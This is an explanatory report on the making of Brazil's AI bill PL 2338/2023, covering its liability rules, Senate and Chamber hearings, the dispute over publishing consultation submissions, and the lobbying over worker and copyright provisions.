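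Mondaq's *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that the April 2024 draft contained an obligation to compensate for damage. The final Senate text relies on existing law instead. Under Article 35, consumers' claims fall under the consumer code, which already makes companies strictly liable for most defective products and services. Under Article 36, other claims fall mainly under the Civil Code, which normally requires proof of fault but imposes strict liability where an activity is risky by nature. A judge deciding between fault-based and strict liability must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk.

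The cleaner loses little by this, because Brazil's constitution already makes the state strictly liable for damage that its agents cause. The job applicant loses more, because an applicant is not the employer's customer and would have to persuade a judge either that automated hiring is a risky activity or that the employer was at fault. Article 37 helps with proving fault, since the judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or the system's workings make proof too burdensome. But the applicant has to go to court to get that help, and courts may classify the same software differently.

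The consumer case for strict liability is that victims would otherwise have to prove somebody was careless, and a person outside the company can seldom tell whether the training data were poor or a test was skipped. The company also chose to use the system and profits from it. It can insure against errors and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas the victim bears the whole loss.

Businesses object that strict liability would make a company liable for errors it could not have prevented, however careful it was. They also argue that small developers would find insurance expensive, and that every dispute about whether a system is high risk would become a dispute about money. In medicine, for example, Brazilian law generally holds doctors liable only when they are at fault. Under the 2023 text, a doctor could have become strictly liable by adopting a high-risk diagnostic tool, even if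 the tool made fewer mistakes than the doctor alone.

LAPIN, a Brazilian research group on internet policy, warned against treating liability as a simple choice between fault and strict liability, according to Senado Federal's summary of contributions. Neither text applies one rule to every case. The 2023 text set the rule in advance by risk class, while the Senate text leaves it to the judge in each case. The Senate's approach suits the doctor, because a court can assess the doctor's tool on its merits, but it works badly for the rejected applicant. The applicant may have lost only one job, which they might not have got anyway, and few people will sue over that without knowing which rule the court will apply.

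## Who took part in writing the bill

On 31 October 2023, Celina Bottino, project director of ITS Rio, testified by video about PL 2338/2023 to the CTIA, the Senate committee on the bill. Ordinary web searches for her name miss this testimony, but the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), records it. She congratulated the committee on its hearings, which she called a chance to "include other voices" and to learn from people with different backgrounds. Some of this was courtesy, since other speakers thanked the committee in much the same way.

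The hearing was about AI in elections and journalism, and Bottino spent most of her ten minutes on deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio made to seem real. She described other countries' laws against them and mentioned that PL 2338/2023 also contained transparency duties. But she doubted that a law would be enough, and thought campaigns to teach people to judge what they see mattered most. When a member of the public asked how to guarantee that AI in elections would be transparent and ethical, Bottino answered that nobody could, partly because people can remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

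Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, told the senators that the bill was not ready. She wanted a council of sector regulators and university research institutes to work out what the bill would mean in each field and then propose a framework. In her closing remarks, Bottino backed the idea and asked for more data and empirical research. She acknowledged that time was short, but pointed out that Europe had debated its law for years and with much more information.

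Kaufman objected that ten minutes at a hearing is too little for so complex a subject, and that giving evidence is very different from working together for months. The format that morning supports the objection, since nine people spoke and each then had two minutes to sum up and answer any of four questions from the public. A council would have examined the subject in more depth but might have heard fewer kinds of people. Kaufman's plan gave places to regulators and universities, left companies to speak through their regulators, and mentioned other organisations only as possible additions.

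The Senate later adopted about half of the plan by assigning AI supervision to a network of existing regulators. Bottino can't take much credit for that, since the federal government's representative at the hearing also wanted strong sector rules, and Zanatta and Rielli describe the sectoral approach as a major concern of business. The network would supervise the law once it exists, whereas Kaufman wanted her council to help design it.

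### The jurists' hearings

In 2022, the jurists' commission planned its work in three stages: public participation, then working meetings and international evidence, then drafting. It published all 102 contributions it received, in full and sorted by theme.

Brazilian civil society saw the commission's creation as a victory but criticised its lack of racial and regional diversity, according to Connected by Data's *Building trust through civil engagement in data and AI* (2023). Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) reports that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists and that its membership did not reflect the interests of people affected by AI products. The education and human rights organisation accepts that the hearings partly made up for this by bringing in a wider range of speakers.

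Mendes and Kira give a more favorable account, saying that the commission held "profound discussions" with civil society and many experts. Mendes was the commission's rapporteur, so she knew the discussions well but was also describing her own work. Both accounts can be true, because a commission can hear varied witnesses and still leave the drafting to people with similar careers, who decide which of the witnesses' points to use.

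### The dispute of May 2024

The CTIA held hearings too, more than ten by September 2024 according to its acting chair, Senator Marcos Pontes. It also took written comments, which caused the dispute.

The Senate gave the public two weeks, until 8 May 2024, to comment on the draft Senator Gomes published in April. It received more than 2,000 pages in response. Fórum Empresarial's *Contribuição acerca do Texto Preliminar da CTIA* (2024) came from 24 business bodies in more than ten sectors. Idec, a consumer group, and ITS Rio both finished their submissions on the last day, and a group of digital rights and criminal justice organisations dated theirs the day after.

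By 17 May the Senate had published none of them. ITS Rio objected that day in an open request, *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024). Only the institute signed it, so there is no evidence that Bottino wrote it.

In its request, ITS Rio argued mostly from precedent. The assembly that wrote the 1988 Constitution received more than 72,000 contributions and made them all public. The consultation on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, published thousands of comments in real time, and the one on the draft LGPD published its comments immediately. ITS Rio's best example was the jurists' 102 contributions, because it involved the same house of Congress and the same bill, whereas the Marco Civil consultation was a partnership between civil society and the Ministry of Justice.

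ITS Rio cited Brazil's access-to-information law as the legal basis for publishing the submissions. It anticipated the objection that they contained personal data, and argued that the LGPD did not prevent publication because the submissions were part of making public policy. It also argued that publication would be easy, since the Senate only had to put the files on its website.

ITS Rio wanted the documents at once because the Senate had extended the deadline to 22 May. If the Senate published the first batch before then, consumer groups and business bodies could answer each other's arguments. Documents published after the vote would come too late to inform it. The institute also worried that the committee's term ended on 18 July, which left about eight weeks after the deadline to read everything. There turned out to be more time, as the committee did not vote until December.

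The Senate apparently published the submissions because of a formal access-to-information request, not ITS Rio's open request. Ronaldo Lemos, a director of the institute, told the committee on 4 September that the formal request had been necessary, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). He did not say who filed it or when the Senate complied, and the audio fails while he is still discussing the subject. Searches found no Senate reply to the open request.

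A less noticed complaint in ITS Rio's submission of 8 May was that the Senate never told contributors which of their suggestions it had accepted or why. Brazil's central bank does so in its consultations. The lack of feedback may matter more than the delay. The published submissions show what each group asked for, but without reasons from the rapporteur, outsiders can only compare the requests with later drafts and guess which ones persuaded him.

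### Workers, artists and researchers

In the clearest case of a late change, Gomes dropped the rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. He did so on 28 November 2024, twelve days before the Senate vote, after requests from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI).

That account comes from Zanatta and Rielli of Data Privacy Brasil, which publicly opposed the change. Searches have not found the CNI's request itself, but the CNI was lobbying over the bill, as Brasil de Fato reported. Its lawyer, Christina Aires, told the September hearing that industry feared new duties for systems in which machines deal only with other machines and pose no risk to anyone's rights.

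That objection doesn't apply to software that ranks employees, though it is a fair one against regulating a factory's sensors. If a supermarket chain buys software to choose staff, its recruiters may be the first to notice that good applicants keep getting low scores. The deleted rule would have given workers like them a part in the assessment, but the Senate text lets the employer decide whether to ask them.

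Senator Marcos Rogério proposed deleting the remaining worker protections, saying they would create excessive bureaucracy and could hinder the adoption of AI, but Gomes rejected the amendment. Under the Senate text, public authorities must still draw up guidelines on job losses, training and collective bargaining. These guidelines are much weaker than a duty on employers, since they give a dismissed worker little to rely on in court.

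Artists and publishers did better. The 2023 text dealt with copyright mainly by allowing research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries to mine protected works for data. At the hearing where Bottino spoke, the president of the National Association of Newspapers warned that the bill's copyright rules could harm journalism, and the government's representative agreed. In April 2024, music, film, publishing and news organisations, along with lawyers' bodies, asked Gomes to add provisions protecting creators and performers, in a letter published by Pró-Música Brasil (2024), the record companies' association.

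The Senate text has the provisions they wanted. Developers must disclose the protected works they used, rights holders can refuse permission outside certain exceptions, and commercial users must pay. Marcos Rogério tried and failed to remove this part too. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer who testified in September, had argued that the copyright rules needed more balance because systems trained on a wide range of publicly available data are safer and produce less made-up information.

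The letter alone probably did not achieve this. The singer Marisa Monte campaigned for clear copyright rules, and Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres were among the artists who signed a later letter to the senators. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that artists also attended the vote. Unions mobilised that autumn too, but they had fewer famous members and faced a powerful domestic opponent, the CNI.

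The Senate's text exempts research, testing and development only before a system reaches the market, as the CNI had asked. The Senate did not adopt the wider exemption that ITS Rio had proposed for scientific systems. The April draft already contained a rule close to the Senate's, so the CNI may have done more to keep that rule than to introduce it.

Business groups did not get everything they asked for. In September, Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, asked the committee to delete Articles 5 and 6, which set out the rights of affected people, but the Senate kept both. Lang also recommended Europe's exemption for systems that perform a "narrow procedural task". The Senate text has a very similar exemption, although Lang acknowledged that the draft already contained some language of this kind.

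Civil society groups also got only part of what they wanted. They kept the chapter on rights but did not get a full ban on police facial recognition. Idec (2024) asked for strict and joint liability for all AI systems, but the Senate left liability to existing law. When Gomes presented his final report on 5 December, he cited the support of the banks' federation, the private health confederation, São Paulo's industry federation and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the digital rights coalition. Zanatta and Rielli, who had worried a week earlier that the bill would be weakened, welcomed the result.

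### Who was missing

The September hearing shows why people complained about representation. Pontes, who preferred a shorter law, had proposed the hearing, which covered self-regulation and good practice. Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) lists five speakers: Lang, Prado, Lemos, Aires, and Matthew Reisman of the business-backed policy centre CIPL. No union, consumer group or anti-racism organisation spoke. Aires said she could not remember who had made one point because she had been agreeing with everyone. A single hearing may reasonably concentrate on one side of a question, and other hearings had broader panels, but this one took place while the committee was deciding what to cut.

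Lemos complained instead that most Brazilians had never heard of the bill. Even people who worked in technology did not know how close it was to approval, he said, and far fewer people had taken part than in the making of the Marco Civil, a law he helped create and whose consultation he ran. He also wanted the AI bill to include more about work, meaning training and productivity rather than protection from dismissal.

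Senators defended the process against its critics. At a hearing on 1 July 2024, one speaker said that the hearings existed so that nobody could claim at the end that they had not been heard. In another Senado Federal transcript, a speaker defending the committee's work said that it submitted every change to contributions and debate, however tiring this was. The number of drafts and hearings supports this account for much of 2024, but much less so for the end of the process. Gomes published one version on 28 November and another on 3 December, and the committee voted on 5 December, which left a week for objections to the removal of the rules on layoffs.

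More than 35,000 people registered support for the bill on the Senate's website. That is a sign of interest, but these people chose to take part, so they may not represent the wider public, and the count doesn't show which version of the bill they wanted.

Participation may be no easier once the law is in force. The Senate text creates a permanent council in which regulators are to cooperate with civil society. In *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica*, Kalil objects that the text does not specify which groups will have seats, who will choose them, or how much their views will count. Kalil worries that the council could give the appearance of consultation without any influence. Later regulations could supply the missing rules, but the government would then decide who advises on its own regulators' work.

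### The Chamber's hearings

Luisa Canziani, who chairs the Chamber of Deputies' special committee, promised a more technical and pluralistic debate, divided by subject, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025). Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September 2025 and provided for balanced panels of speakers with a range of views.

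From the second hearing on, 33.1% of the speakers were from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from universities and technical bodies, according to a count by Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The count depends on how one classifies people with several affiliations, and it doesn't measure influence. The private sector includes companies with opposing interests, such as a newspaper that wants payment for its articles and an AI developer that would have to pay.

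ITS Rio has continued to take part in the debate in Congress. In 2026 Sérgio Branco, one of its founders, spoke at a hearing on the bill's effects on the media, held by Congress's advisory council on communication.

The dispute has since moved from the hearings to the resulting text. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) reports that on 10 December 2025, a year after the Senate vote, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to release his report and allow time to study it. In 2026, CGI.br, the internet steering committee, similarly asked for an interval between the publication of the new text and the vote. They asked for this time because, in the Senate's last week on the bill, the committee voted two days after Gomes's final version.
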